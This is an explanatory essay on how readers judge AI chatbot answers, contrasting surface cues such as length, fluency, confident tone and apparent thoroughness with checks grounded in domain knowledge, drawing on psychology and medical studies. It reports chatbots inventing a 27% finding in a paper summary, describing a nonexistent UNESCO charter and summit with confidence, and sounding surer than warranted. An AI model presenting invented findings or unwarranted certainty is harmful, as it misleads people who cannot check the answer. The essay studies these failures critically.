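# Surface cues and domain checks in how people judge the quality of AI answers

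## What a reader can know about the quality of an answer

People who ask AI chatbots questions have to decide which answers to believe, usually without ever learning whether an answer was right. They judge an answer by what they can see on the page, such as its length or confident tone, or by what they already know about the subject. Researchers in psychology, medicine and computer science have studied how well each approach works. Their findings also matter for how companies build AI models, because companies use preference votes, in which a person picks the better of two answers, to rank and train the models.

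Illingworth (2026) describes one such answer in *AI Invented a Finding in My Own Research Paper*. In April 2026, Illingworth asked Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, to summarise a research paper, and the summary included a claim that the paper had proved poetry boosts memory by 27%. The paper, which Illingworth wrote with Kirsten Jack in 2018, was a qualitative study of poems about environmental change that people wrote at workshops in Manchester and Bristol. It did not measure memory or contain the 27% figure, and the summary also gave the wrong year. But the summary was well written, had the tone of an abstract, and gave an exact percentage, which makes a sentence feel checked. Illingworth writes that if the paper had been somebody else's, the summary alone would have given no way of knowing that the finding was invented. Invented references have since almost disappeared from the answers Illingworth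 gets, but this creates another problem because people who seldom meet errors stop looking for them.

The actual quality of an answer is mainly whether it is right, and its perceived quality is how good a reader thinks it is. A surface cue is a feature that a reader can notice without knowing the subject, such as length, fluency, formatting or tone. The 27% worked as a surface cue because anyone can see that a number is exact. A domain check tests the content of an answer against what the judge knows about the field independently of the answer. Illingworth made such a check by remembering the study. The knowledge has to be independent because a reader who has just learnt about a topic from the answer has nothing to test it with.

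An expert has trained knowledge of the field a question belongs to. Anyone without it is a novice in that field, so a cardiologist is a novice when reading about tax law. Surface cues can affect judgements of other qualities. In a halo effect, one good impression, such as of completeness, leads a judge to rate accuracy higher. Knowing who wrote an answer can also sway a judge. To rule that out, researchers use blind rating, in which they do not tell the judge whether a person or an AI wrote the text.

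Outcome feedback is learning afterwards whether an answer was right. People who ask for a line of code often get this feedback within seconds, when the program runs or fails. The outcome of health advice can be harder to interpret. The Guardian's *Alarm at false health advice on Google AI* (2026) reported that Google's AI summaries had advised people with pancreatic cancer to avoid high-fat foods. According to Search Engine Journal, Anna Jewell of the charity Pancreatic Cancer UK called the advice "completely incorrect" and possibly dangerous, while Google disputed the reporting and said that many of the examples were based on incomplete screenshots. A patient who followed such advice and lost weight could not tell whether the diet or the disease was the cause.

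### The lens model

The psychologist Egon Brunswik developed a general model of this problem from an idea of his colleague Fritz Heider. Brunswik studied perception, in which people have no direct access to an object's size or distance, only to signs of it. *Kenneth R. Hammond’s contributions to the study of judgment and decision making* (Dhami and Mumpower, 2018) describes how Brunswik's student Hammond adapted the model to study judgement, including that of clinicians.

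Kaufmann, Adelman and colleagues (2025) set out the modern version of the model in *Brunswik's Lens Model*. The left side of the diagram shows the hidden property, which for a chatbot's answer is its correctness, and the right side shows the person's judgement. The visible cues are between them, like the glass of a lens. The lines on the left represent cue validity, which is how strongly each cue is associated with the hidden property. The lines on the right represent cue use, which is how strongly each cue moves the judgement, whether or not it should. The correlation between judgement and truth over many cases, called achievement, measures how well the person does.

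In 1955 Hammond had ten clinical psychologists estimate the IQ of 78 patients from four features of their responses to inkblots. The patients had also taken a standard IQ test, so Hammond could measure how the features related to both the estimates and the test scores. The psychologists' median achievement, or agreement with the test, was 0.47 on a scale where 0 is no agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. A study of AI answers needs an equivalent of that IQ test, usually an answer key or a verdict from specialists. Ordinary readers don't have one, so they cannot find out which cues deserve weight.

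A formula from 1964, the lens model equation, breaks achievement down. In simplified form:

achievement = predictability × consistency × matching + remainder

Predictability is how well the cues predict the truth when given the best possible weights. Consistency is how steadily the judge applies the same weights, and people often judge identical cues differently on different occasions. Matching is how closely the judge's weights resemble the best ones. The remainder covers whatever the judge picks up beyond the listed cues. Suppose the surface cues of an answer have a predictability of 0.2. A perfectly consistent reader with ideal weights then reaches an achievement of 0.2, and reading those cues more carefully will not raise it. To do better, the reader needs another source of information, such as a domain check.

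Schlicker, Baum and colleagues (2025) applied the lens to AI systems in *How do we assess the trustworthiness of AI?*. On their account, an accurate assessment depends on four things: a relevant cue has to exist, and the person must have access to it, notice it, and give it the right weight. Readers who had only Illingworth's summary lacked access, because the telling evidence was in the original paper. Other cues are easy to notice but have little relevance. *Designing for Responsible Trust in AI Systems*, a 2022 paper on how people come to trust such systems, describes how cues trigger quick mental rules, such as the rule that a page with many links has depth. Some of these cues have no direct connection with the trustworthiness of the content, so they can produce unwarranted trust.

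### Telling right from wrong, and trusting in general

A reader who believes nine in ten chatbot answers may be good at judging a set of mostly good answers, or may just believe whatever chatbots write. Schlicker and colleagues treat the general propensity to trust as a fairly stable disposition that varies between people who use the same system. This propensity is separate from discrimination, which is how much higher a reader rates right answers than wrong ones.

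To separate them, a researcher needs two figures: the share of right answers that the judge accepts (the hit rate, H) and the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts (the false alarm rate, F). Signal detection theory, a branch of statistics for decisions under uncertainty, turns these into two scores:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve. The score d′ measures how well the judge tells right answers from wrong ones, and a d′ of zero means the judge accepts both at the same rate. The score c measures the judge's general leaning toward accepting or refusing answers, with negative values for accepting and positive values for refusing.

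In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) applied these scores to ten datasets with more than 41,000 human decisions, on matters ranging from skin cancer to faked videos. The AI was right in 77% of cases. When it contradicted a person's first judgement, people switched to its view 34% of the time if it was right and 20% of the time if it was wrong. Putting those averages into the formulas gives a d′ of roughly 0.4, which indicates a modest ability to tell good advice from bad, and a c of roughly 0.6, which indicates a marked reluctance to take any advice. The result shows that people can be weak at telling good advice from bad without being gullible. However, the advice consisted of classifications such as "malignant" or "benign", without a chatbot's polished prose, so the reluctance may not carry over to chatbot answers.

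### A hundred answers

Suppose 80 out of 100 answers are right. That proportion is plausible for some subjects. Houston (2026), in *How accurate are AI chatbots when we ask them a medical question?*, reported a test in which a fifth of the medical answers from five chatbots were "highly problematic", although an answer can be problematic without being plainly false.

Suppose that 80 of 100 answers are right, and that 60% of the right answers and 60% of the wrong ones look thorough. A reader who accepts only thorough-looking answers keeps 48 right ones and 12 wrong ones, so 80% of the accepted answers are right, the same proportion as in the full set. Now suppose that a second reader knows the field and has a check that rejects 60% of the wrong answers and, by mistake, 5% of the right ones. That reader keeps 76 right answers and 8 wrong ones, so about 90% of the accepted answers are right.

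| Reader's rule | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Share right among those accepted | Correct decisions out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept everything | 80 | 20 | 80% | 80 |
| Accept what looks thorough | 48 | 12 | 80% | 56 |
| Accept what passes the domain check | 76 | 8 | 90% | 88 |

The last column counts right answers accepted plus wrong answers refused. By that measure, the reader who insists on thoroughness does a good deal worse than one who believes everything, because that reader rejects 32 right answers to catch 8 wrong ones. The reader with the domain check accepts more answers than the reader who insists on thoroughness, 84 against 60. Scepticism helps only if the reader can tell right answers from wrong ones. Discarding half the answers at random would, on average, also leave a set that is 80% right.

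The general rule is easiest to state in odds. Before any filtering, the odds that an answer is right are 80 to 20, or 4 to 1. After filtering:

new odds = old odds × (share of right answers that pass ÷ share of wrong answers that pass)

Suppose 80 of 100 answers are right. If 60% of right answers and 60% of wrong answers look thorough, accepting only thorough-looking answers leaves the odds of being right at 4:1. A domain check that 95% of right answers and 40% of wrong answers pass multiplies those odds by 0.95 ÷ 0.40, or about 2.4, raising them to 9.5:1. A surface cue can also help if it is even slightly more common among right answers. If only 50% of the wrong answers looked thorough, 48 of the 58 accepted answers would be right, or 83%. If 70% did, 48 of 62 would be right, or 77%, and the reader would have done better to accept every answer. Whether a cue helps or harms with real answers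 depends on the cue and the subject, and experiments on single cues have to settle it.

### When every answer is fluent

Fluency is of little use for telling right answers from wrong ones, because nearly all answers from current chatbots are fluent. Suppose that 80 of the 100 answers are right and 98 are fluent. Even if both of the clumsy answers are wrong, 80 of the 98 fluent answers are right, which is just under 82%. A reader who relied on fluency would gain less than two percentage points. The rare garbled answer may still deserve suspicion.

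Fluency varied more in human writing, and it was informative because a clear, well-ordered page about kidney disease took hours of work and some grasp of the subject. People who had neither seldom produced one. Suppose, to use invented percentages, that 60% of well-founded texts were fluent and only 20% of unfounded ones. The fraction in the rule above would be 3, and odds of 4 to 1 that a text was sound would become 12 to 1, so about 92% of the fluent texts would be sound. The argument requires only that writing fluently took less effort for informed authors than for uninformed ones. A language model needs the same small amount of computation to produce a fluent paragraph whether the content is right or wrong.

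Schlicker and colleagues make the same argument about human-like manner in machines. Developers can give any system such a manner regardless of its abilities, so the manner doesn't indicate how trustworthy the system is, yet people may rely on it heavily. In terms of the lens, people still use the cue even though its validity has fallen. Readers learnt to respect good prose from decades of human writing, and without outcome feedback they have little occasion to unlearn this. AI answers still vary a good deal in length, so this argument alone does not show that length is uninformative.

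### Novices, experts and credibility before chatbots

The idea that experts look past the surface features novices rely on owes much to a study of physics problems. Chi, Feltovich and Glaser (1981), in *Categorization and Representation of Physics Problems by Experts and Novices*, asked eight doctoral students and eight undergraduates who had just finished a mechanics course to sort 24 textbook problems by how they would solve them, without actually solving them. The undergraduates put problems about blocks on slopes in one pile and those about rotating things in another. The doctoral students grouped problems by the physical law that governed the solution, such as the conservation of energy, even when the objects had nothing in common. Both groups made between eight and nine piles on average. The doctoral students took about 45 seconds per problem, compared with 30 for the undergraduates,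 perhaps because they were working out something the text did not state.

In a follow-up, the researchers wrote problems whose surface features suggested the wrong principle. Two were worded in terms of energy but required the conservation of momentum. The paper gives only one novice's sorting in full, and that novice filed both under energy. The researchers also asked eight novices and eight experts to circle the words that helped them judge how hard a problem was. The two groups circled largely the same words, though the experts circled fewer. In the interviews, however, the experts drew conclusions from those words, such as that no outside force was acting, which the novices almost never did. This suggests that the experts' advantage lay in what they could infer from the text rather than in which words they noticed.

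These were small samples, with only two experts and two novices in the interviews, and later work has found a less clear difference between the groups. Hardiman, Dufresne and Mestre confirmed in *The relation between problem categorization and problem solving among experts and novices* that experts relied mainly on deep structure, but they also found that misleading surface similarities clearly hurt experts' performance and that novices could use principles. Mason and Singh repeated the sorting task with whole classes in *Categorization of Mechanics Problems by Students in Large Introductory Physics Courses*, using some of the original problems, and their results contrasted with those from 1981.

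The psychologists Richard Petty and John Cacioppo studied how people judge messages when they may or may not think carefully about them. Their theory, the elaboration likelihood model, is based on how much people elaborate. TheorizeIt, a reference site on theories, quotes their 1986 book's definition of elaboration as "the extent to which a person scrutinizes the issue-relevant arguments" in a message. People who scrutinise a message closely take the central route and judge it by its content, while those who lack the motivation or ability take the peripheral route and rely on simple cues. Simply Psychology's *Elaboration Likelihood Model* includes among these cues the speaker's apparent expertise and the number of arguments, whatever their quality. The second cue is close to what makes a long chatbot answer look thorough.

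In the original experiments, which JoVE re-enacts on video, participants believed they were rating the sound quality of recorded arguments. The researchers were actually varying how much the issue affected participants personally, what the arguments were, and how expert the source was. The theory predicts that the arguments will matter most to people with a personal stake in the issue, while the source's expertise will matter most to people without one. If that is right, expertise makes people able to judge content but doesn't ensure that they are motivated to, and a hurried specialist may read much as a novice does.

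The closest precursor to today's studies of AI answers is *Experts vs. Online Consumers* (Stanford, Tauber and colleagues, 2002), in which eight health experts and seven finance experts each assessed ten websites in their own field. A parallel study, *How Do People Evaluate a Web Site's Credibility?*, collected judgements from 2,684 members of the public on a wider set of sites that included these twenty. Overall, 46.1% of the public's comments mentioned the look of the design. For the health sites, 41.8% of the public's comments mentioned it, compared with 7.6% of the experts' comments. For the finance sites, the figures were 54.6% and 16.4%. One member of the public who preferred a health site wrote "I cannot really say why", then guessed that it was the page layout or the colours.

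The experts often judged sites on something other than a domain check. The health experts commented most on a site's name and reputation (43.9% of comments), then on whether it cited its sources. The finance experts commented most on the scope and quantity of the information, then on the company's motives and bias. None of their comments were categorized as being about the accuracy of the information.

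The experts and the public also agreed more in their rankings than in their reasons. Their published rankings have a rank correlation of about 0.86 for the health sites and 0.82 for the finance sites. This is probably because in 2002 a professional look took money and staff, which reputable institutions had, so design was a fairly valid cue to quality. The exception was the investment site ShareBuilder, which the public ranked third and the experts seventh. It is consistent with this explanation, since one expert found the site clear and easy to use but thin on information. Stanford and colleagues assumed that the experts were the better judges and did not test the sites' statements for accuracy, so the rankings can show how closely the two groups agreed but not which was right.

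Their public participants were volunteers who looked at sites the researchers had assigned. *Please advise*, a later pair of studies on online health and financial advice, objected that such volunteers are not real consumers, and instead examined people who had sought advice on their own initiative. These people named signs of trustworthiness similar to those experts named, as the elaboration likelihood model would predict for readers with something at stake.

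## Length, fluency, confident tone and apparent thoroughness

People who judged websites in 2002 could compare page designs and company names. Answers from one chatbot all appear in the same window under the same name, so design and reputation can't help a reader decide which answers to believe. The reader can still compare how long the answers are, how easily they read, how confident they sound and how thorough they seem.

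### Length

An answer's length, in words or characters, is a sensible cue because people who know little about a subject tend to run out of things to say, and a longer answer has more room for reasons, exceptions and warnings. But even among people, word count can be a weak sign of knowledge. Bower, Han and colleagues (2024), in *How experts and novices judge other people’s knowledgeability from language use*, had 100 people describe pictures on subjects such as basketball and classic rock, and tested them on those subjects. The correlation between people's scores and the number of words they wrote was only 0.10, which the researchers did not count as evidence of a link. The descriptions had a median of seven words, so longer texts might reveal more.

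In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) tested how length affects trust in AI answers. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a collection of exam questions ranging from high-school to professional level. The researchers selected 350 questions for each model. A small version of OpenAI's GPT-4o gave short answers to 336 trivia questions. Then 301 adults in the United States each read 40 questions with a model's answers and explanations, and estimated the probability that each answer was right.

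In one experiment, 122 participants read the models' default explanations. In another, 179 participants read explanations in nine styles, which combined three lengths with three levels of certainty. The long explanations had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model. For the short ones, the researchers told the model to use as few words as possible, and the median was 24 to 34 words. The shortest of the three lengths gave no reasons and had a median of nine words. Every explanation began by stating that the model was sure, somewhat sure or not sure of its answer. The researchers rotated the styles so that each question appeared about equally often in each one.

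Steyvers and colleagues found that participants were more confident in answers with long explanations than in those with short ones, and least confident in answers without reasons. The longer explanations did not make participants better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The researchers measured this ability with the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen right answer received a higher rating than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1. The AUC was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for answers without reasons, and the statistical analysis moderately favoured no real difference between them.

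These participants had little chance of making a domain check. On the multiple-choice questions, they also chose an answer themselves, and they picked the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. Participants who thought they knew a topic fairly well were not clearly better than the others at telling correct answers from incorrect ones, although they had only estimated their own knowledge.

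Unlike the long explanations, the briefest answers gave no reasons, so comparing the two mixes the effect of more words with the effect of seeing any reasons. Comparing long explanations with short ones comes closer to isolating length. Steyvers and colleagues also chose questions across the full range of difficulty for the models, which lowered the models' accuracy to between 50% and 63%. Anyone who trusted the models because chatbots are usually right would therefore look overconfident. But the choice of questions can't explain the effect of length, because the same questions appeared at every length.

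Longer answers also please people who want advice. In *Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence–Generated Responses to Patient Messages*, Kim, Chen and colleagues (2024) had AI systems answer 59 messages with medical questions that patients had sent to clinicians. They then asked 30 laypeople to rate their satisfaction with the AI's and the clinicians' replies from 1 to 5. The average was 3.96 for the AI and 3.05 for the clinicians. The AI replies averaged about 1,471 characters (roughly 250 words), and the clinicians' replies 254 characters (roughly 40 words).

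Among the clinicians' replies, satisfaction rose with length. A reply one standard deviation (a measure of typical spread) longer scored 0.23 standard deviations higher on satisfaction. Among the AI replies the figure was 0.10, which could easily be due to chance. Kim and colleagues suggest that extreme brevity may lower satisfaction. If so, extra length helps only up to a threshold, so forty words may be too few to answer a worried patient while the difference between 200 and 300 words hardly matters. Alternatively, length may be a better cue in clinicians' replies than in AI ones, because a busy clinician who writes more has probably dealt with more of the question, whereas a language model can add a paragraph with almost no extra work.

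The details give the threshold explanation mixed support. Doctors in internal medicine wrote the shortest replies, averaging 146 characters, yet satisfaction with those replies was practically unrelated to length. The gap between 0.23 and 0.10 is also smaller than the margin of error, by a rough calculation from the published p-values, so the two groups of replies may not really differ. The overall comparison doesn't isolate length either, since Kim and colleagues compared clinicians' everyday replies with those of the AI system that clinicians had rated best. A fairer test would compare answers of similar length, as in one medical study.

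In *Not Too Short, Not Too Long*, Friedman, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether people catch errors more easily in AI answers of a certain length. They showed 24 working professionals 15 critical-thinking exercises with responses from OpenAI's GPT-5, and asked whether each response was correct. Eight were correct, and in the other seven the researchers had put an error into the conclusion but left the reasoning intact, so a careful reader could notice the mismatch without special knowledge. The responses ran from 42 to 150 words, and they sorted them into three groups by length.

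| Length of response | Right responses accepted | Wrong responses accepted | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 72% | 76% | −0.1 |
| Medium | 81% | 46% | 1.0 |
| Long | 80% | 69% | 0.3 |

The percentages are estimates from Friedman and colleagues' statistical model, and the last column is d′ calculated from them. With short responses, people accepted wrong conclusions about as often as right ones. They did best with medium ones, which might mean that some explanation helps and too much tires the reader. But there were only seven wrong responses, two or three at each length, so the medium group may just have contained the errors that were easiest to see. The results do count against the simple idea that longer explanations help people find mistakes. Length also influences large sets of preference votes.

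### Fluency

Processing fluency is how easily a person takes in information, and a text is fluent if most readers take it in easily. Schwarz (2020) treats this ease as a metacognitive experience (a feeling about one's own thinking) and connects it with judgements of truth, trust, risk, popularity and beauty. The feeling can come from how the text is presented, such as how long it stays on the screen, or from how easily the reader grasps its meaning.

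Ease of processing is a reasonable guide to truth if people come across true statements more often than false ones, because familiar statements are easier to process. But features unrelated to truth, such as the colour of the text, can also make a statement easier to process. Reber and Schwarz (1999), in *Effects of perceptual fluency on judgments of truth*, showed 229 undergraduates 32 statements that placed a city in a country. Some statements appeared in blue or red, which stood out against a white background, and others in green, yellow or light blue, which were harder to see. The students judged statements true more often when the colour was easy to see.

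The effect was small, at about 0.13 standard deviations. Repeating a statement has a larger effect, averaging about 0.49 across 70 studies. Someone who reads the same false claim in several chatbot answers may therefore be more likely to believe it than someone who reads it once in a clear font.

People can also learn to associate high fluency with falseness, as *The differential effects of fluency due to repetition* (Silva, Garcia-Marques and Mello, 2016) showed in experiments. The usual link between fluency and truth was harder to reverse when the fluency came from repetition than when it came from colour contrast. This learning depends on outcome feedback.

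Disfluency can count against a writer. *Consequences of Erudite Vernacular Utilized Irrespective of Necessity* (Oppenheimer, 2006) reports that most undergraduates admit to using more complicated words to seem intelligent. But in three experiments that varied a text's complexity, readers judged writers to be less intelligent when their texts were more complex. Readers were judging the writer's intelligence and not whether the text was true, but the result suggests that fluency can mislead in both directions. A novice may trust a wrong answer because it reads smoothly and doubt a right one because it uses unfamiliar technical terms.

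Few studies of AI answers vary fluency by itself, probably because clumsy AI answers have become rare. Instead, researchers have tested whether people can tell true texts from false ones when both are fluent. In *Beyond "Made with AI"*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked 81 people without expertise in the topics to rate summaries about silk, matcha tea and quantum computing from 0 (completely fabricated) to 10 (completely factual). The researchers wrote false summaries that matched the true ones in length, tone and scholarly style. One false summary said silk production began under an emperor of the "Hua Dynasty", which never existed.

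When participants saw only the text, they rated false summaries 6.28 on average and true ones 5.78, a difference that chance could explain. One participant said the texts "sound believable and well written". Each participant also rated a summary alongside a panel showing how many of its claims had support, which the researchers ensured was always correct. These ratings averaged 8.08 for true summaries and 3.93 for false ones. People were evidently willing to doubt a polished text when they had a valid cue.

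The experiment did not include any badly written summaries, so it can't show that fluency caused the trust. The topics also differed between conditions. Among summaries shown alone, the true one was always about quantum computing and the false ones were about silk or matcha. If people are generally more doubtful about quantum computing, they would rate the true summary lower, which would hide some of their ability to tell true summaries from false ones.

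Job applications show what can happen when good writing becomes easy to produce. Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, studied Freelancer.com, a website where employers hire people for short projects. Before language models arrived, employers would pay considerably more for workers who tailored their applications to the job, but afterwards they would not. The researchers also simulated a market in which written applications carry no information about ability, and found that employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often.

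*Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025) studies an online labour platform that gave some workers an AI tool for writing cover letters. After the platform introduced the tool, the correlation between how well a letter fitted the job and whether the employer called back fell by 52%. The fall was immediate, and it was larger among experienced employers. Employers gave more attention to applicants' work histories instead.

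Tailoring a letter is different from writing fluently, but both used to take effort. The employers adjusted quickly, which suggests that people don't always keep trusting a cue after it stops being valid. But their situation is unusual because they read many applications for the same job and later see how the work turns out. Someone who asks a chatbot about a rash usually reads one answer and may never learn whether it was right.

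### Confident tone

A confident tone is wording that expresses certainty, such as "I am sure" or a plain statement without "probably". In conversation between people, it is a reasonable cue to accuracy because honest people often admit when they are guessing. People who are confidently wrong can also lose the respect of others, a deterrent that doesn't apply to a language model.

In the experiment by Steyvers and colleagues, the certainty expressed in an answer strongly affected people's confidence in it, for all three models. Participants were most confident in answers worded as sure, less confident in those worded as somewhat sure, and least confident in those worded as not sure. They understood the wording correctly, but it didn't indicate accuracy because the researchers had told the models which tone to use.

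One question was what two carts have in common after they collide and stick together. GPT-3.5 correctly answered that they have the same velocity. When the researchers told it to sound unsure, it cast doubt on that answer by adding that the carts might be moving in different directions, which is impossible for carts that are stuck together.

The models contained better information about their own accuracy than their explanations conveyed. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text, so the researchers could read off the probabilities of options A, B, C and D. For the trivia questions, they asked the model whether its answer was true and used the probability of "true". These probabilities had an AUC of about 0.75 for GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 and 0.78 for the GPT-4o model. People who read the default explanations reached only 0.59 to 0.60.

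The researchers also measured calibration error, which is the average gap between people's confidence and the share of answers that were right. In the GPT-3.5 experiments it was about 29 percentage points. A reader can have good calibration but poor discrimination. For example, someone who gives every answer a 55% chance of being right, when 55% of them are, is perfectly calibrated but can't tell right answers from wrong ones.

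Steyvers and colleagues then simulated a model whose wording matches its probabilities. They set two thresholds, θ₁ and θ₂, and applied this rule to the model's probability p for its answer:

- not sure, if p is at most θ₁
- somewhat sure, if p is between θ₁ and θ₂
- sure, if p is above θ₂

When the researchers kept only the ratings in which the tone happened to follow the rule, both calibration and discrimination improved. However, participants' own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not become more accurate, since a novice warned that A is probably wrong still doesn't know whether to choose B, C or D. Matching the tone to the probabilities also has a limited benefit, because a reader who has only the tone to go on can't expect to discriminate between right and wrong answers better than the probabilities do.

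Steyvers and colleagues offer two possible reasons why models sound surer than they should, though the experiments tested neither. First, companies train models on people's preferences, which may reward convincing explanations. Second, a model generates text one piece at a time, so once it has given an answer, it may continue with whatever best fits that answer.

These results come from models released in 2024 or earlier, but in 2025 chatbots could still sound certain about things that do not exist. Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues (2025), in *Plausibility as Failure*, asked ChatGPT, Google's Gemini, the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek and the French chatbot Le Chat about invented documents and events. Le Chat described the changes made by a nonexistent UNESCO charter on AI education and said it was adopted in May 2025. Gemini correctly replied that the charter did not exist, but it also described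 the results of a Brussels summit that never took place. The study's six trick questions are too few to show how often this happens, and ordinary questions rarely ask about invented things.

Another way to estimate a model's certainty is to ask it the same question several times. In a separate test, Zhang and colleagues did this with GPT-4o mini, collecting five answers to each of 200 questions, and checked how often the answers contradicted one another. Contradictions separated wrong answers from right ones with an AUC of 0.60, modestly better than guessing. The method also misses any error that the model repeats every time. If a chatbot based its tone on this consistency, it would still sound sure of many wrong answers. Newer models may do better, but a reader can't tell from tone alone whether a model's confidence deserves trust.

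### Apparent thoroughness

Apparent thoroughness is the impression that an answer has covered its subject. It comes from features such as the number of points, headings, references, exact details and visible reasoning steps. Longer answers often look more thorough, but an 80-word list with five headings and three references can look more thorough than a 300-word paragraph that keeps restating one idea.

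An answer is complete if it includes everything the person needed. This is much harder to judge than apparent thoroughness, because a reader can't count the points that are missing.

Among people, specific detail is a good cue to knowledge. In their picture experiment, Bower and colleagues counted a detail as specific if the writer could not have got it from the picture alone, such as a person's name. People who scored above 90% on the quiz gave about three times as many specific details as those who scored below 50%. Only 14% of the details were false.

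Another 160 people then read pairs of descriptions and chose the writer who they thought knew more. They also took the quiz, so the researchers could see how knowledge changed the way people judged. The statistical model gives each true detail a weight of 0.32 in people's choices. The weight of a false detail depends on the judge's own quiz score, written as a proportion:

weight of a false detail = 0.32 − 0.36 × judge's quiz score

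The researchers fitted a similar model to the writers' actual scores. The table compares the two models, using weights calculated from the published figures. A positive weight means the detail counts in the writer's favour.

| | True detail | False detail |
|---|---|---|
| What the detail indicates about the writer's knowledge | +0.22 | −0.04 |
| Weight given by a judge who scored 50% | +0.32 | +0.14 |
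| Weight given by a judge who scored 75% | +0.32 | +0.05 |
| Weight given by a judge who scored 90% | +0.32 | 0.00 |

Judges who knew little gave a false detail almost half as much credit as a true one. Those who knew a lot gave false details no credit but did not penalise them much. Crediting every detail worked fairly well here because most details were true. Judges picked the more knowledgeable writer 65% of the time after reading one description from each, and 74% after reading twelve. Even someone who knew how both writers had done on half of the quiz could predict the winner of the other half only 79% of the time.

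The same habit is riskier with a chatbot, which can produce exact details without any basis for them. The summary of Illingworth's paper, for example, included an invented figure of 27%.

In *Comparative Analysis of Large Language Model and Physician-Generated Responses*, Vedder, Blank and colleagues (2025) collected 200 questions about weight-loss surgery from patients and had both GPT-4o and two specialists answer them. The AI answers averaged 607 characters and the specialists' 263. In a blind rating, 189 patients gave the AI answers 4.5 out of 5 for completeness and the specialists' answers 3.4. Another specialist, also blind to who had written them, found the two sets similarly complete.

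One question was whether a patient could take the antibiotic cefuroxime for an ear infection after surgery. The specialist wrote that a gastric bypass can reduce the absorption of medicines but that cefuroxime should still work well enough. The AI wrote that the drug was usually fine if the patient had no allergies or other reasons to avoid it, and advised following the instructions and watching for side effects. The AI's answer was longer and gave more advice, but it did not mention absorption, which is the reason surgery might matter. A patient who did not know about absorption would have no reason to notice the omission.

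The results show that patients can see a large difference in completeness between answers where a specialist sees little, but they do not prove that the patients were mistaken. The patients may have valued things that the specialist took for granted, such as advice on what to do next. The survey also combined completeness with satisfaction in a single rating, and only one specialist, a member of the research team, checked the answers.

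References can create the same impression. Oliveira and colleagues had three academic researchers from their own team evaluate the four chatbots' answers without knowing which chatbot had written which. The three rounds of evaluation had ten, seven and six questions. The evaluators tended to treat a dense answer with many references as a good one, even when the references were irrelevant or unreliable. They sometimes marked down answers that had few references.

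Asked about bus passengers' rights when a trip is delayed, Gemini wrote 1,551 words and Le Chat 386. Oliveira and colleagues judged that the quality of Gemini's answer did not match its length, but the evaluators did not always object to it. Another question was about planning a trip to Japan to see the cherry blossom, with travel possible only in mid-May. Le Chat suggested three festivals that take place earlier in the year, and mentioned only at the end that the trees have usually finished flowering by mid-May. The evaluators rarely reported such irrelevant material, and one of them complained that a clear and complete answer was too brief.

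The evaluators also often mixed up the criteria in their comments on the forms, which asked about correctness, depth, relevance, bias and other qualities. For example, they discussed depth under correctness. This looks like a halo effect from a general impression of completeness, but the forms may also have been confusing. Some of the confusion remained after the researchers simplified the forms in later rounds.

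This is weak evidence for how people in general judge references. The study had only three evaluators, and the researchers did not vary the number of references while keeping everything else the same. Answers with more references were often longer, so either feature could have impressed the evaluators. But the evaluators were academics who knew the study was about errors, and they still missed some.

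Visible reasoning also makes an answer look thorough. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026), participants judged eight AI answers, half of them wrong, and earned 25 cents for each correct judgement. People who saw the model's reasoning steps, or an explanation written after the answer, accepted more of the answers as correct. The payment gave them some reason to be careful, so indifference probably doesn't explain the result. Each group had only 25 people.

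Experience with AI may help people judge its suggestions. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) measured how often people switched to an AI's suggestion after reading an explanation of it. People without experience of AI switched 76.7% of the time when the suggestion was right and 73.3% when it was wrong. For people with experience, the figures were 51.1% and 36.9%. The experienced people were more sceptical and also somewhat better at telling right suggestions from wrong ones (a d′ of about 0.4, compared with 0.1 for the inexperienced group), but they rejected nearly half of the right suggestions.

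An explanation can raise people's trust in an AI answer even when they don't find the explanation especially trustworthy. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) compared several ways to help people check AI answers against a document. People relied on the AI more and trusted it more when they had an AI-written explanation than when they had only the document, but they didn't trust the explanation more than they trusted the document. They relied on the AI less when they had a selection of passages instead. Readers can check an answer against a passage, whereas an explanation may repeat the answer's mistake at greater length.

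### When each cue is valid

A short answer is a warning sign when the question calls for several pieces of information and the answer has room for only one. The trivia answers in the experiment by Steyvers and colleagues had a median of two words, and a two-word answer to a trivia question can be complete. Someone who asks how to take a new medicine needs a longer answer, because they may need to know the dose, the side effects and what to avoid. Readers can therefore judge a short answer by whether it covers what the question requires. Comparing it with a longer answer can mislead, because the longer one may add only general advice.

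Readers can notice some omissions without knowing the field. In the study by Oliveira and colleagues, one question asked for help getting to a meeting by public transport, and one evaluator noticed that DeepSeek's answer contained no actual train schedule. Anyone who remembers what they asked for can make that check, although another evaluator gave the same answer full marks for relevance. Only a domain check can reveal that an answer has left out a risk the reader has never heard of, such as the effect of a gastric bypass on how the body absorbs medicines.

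Fluency is a better guide to whether a reader will understand an answer than to whether the answer is true. A correct answer is of little use to a patient who can't follow it, so it makes sense to prefer the clearer of two answers that give the same advice. But clarity is a poor reason to believe one answer over another when they disagree.

A confident tone is a valid cue to the extent that the model sounds less sure when it is more likely to be wrong. If a chatbot adds the same warning to every answer, the warning doesn't help the reader choose between them, even if it is true. References are a valid cue when they exist and support the claim beside them, which a reader can often check by opening them. Gemini's references for the invented summit were credible sources on related topics, so neither their number nor their reputation would have exposed the error.

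A long answer can still leave out critical information. In the study of weight-loss surgery, the AI's answers were on average more than twice as long as the specialists', but one was potentially dangerous to patients because of such an omission. The specialist who checked the answers corrected 13 of the 200 from the AI and 9 of the 200 from the other specialists.

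## How experts check an answer against their field

When experts explain what is wrong with an AI answer, their reasons fall roughly into five kinds of domain check. Each kind uses different knowledge and misses some errors.

### Five kinds of domain check

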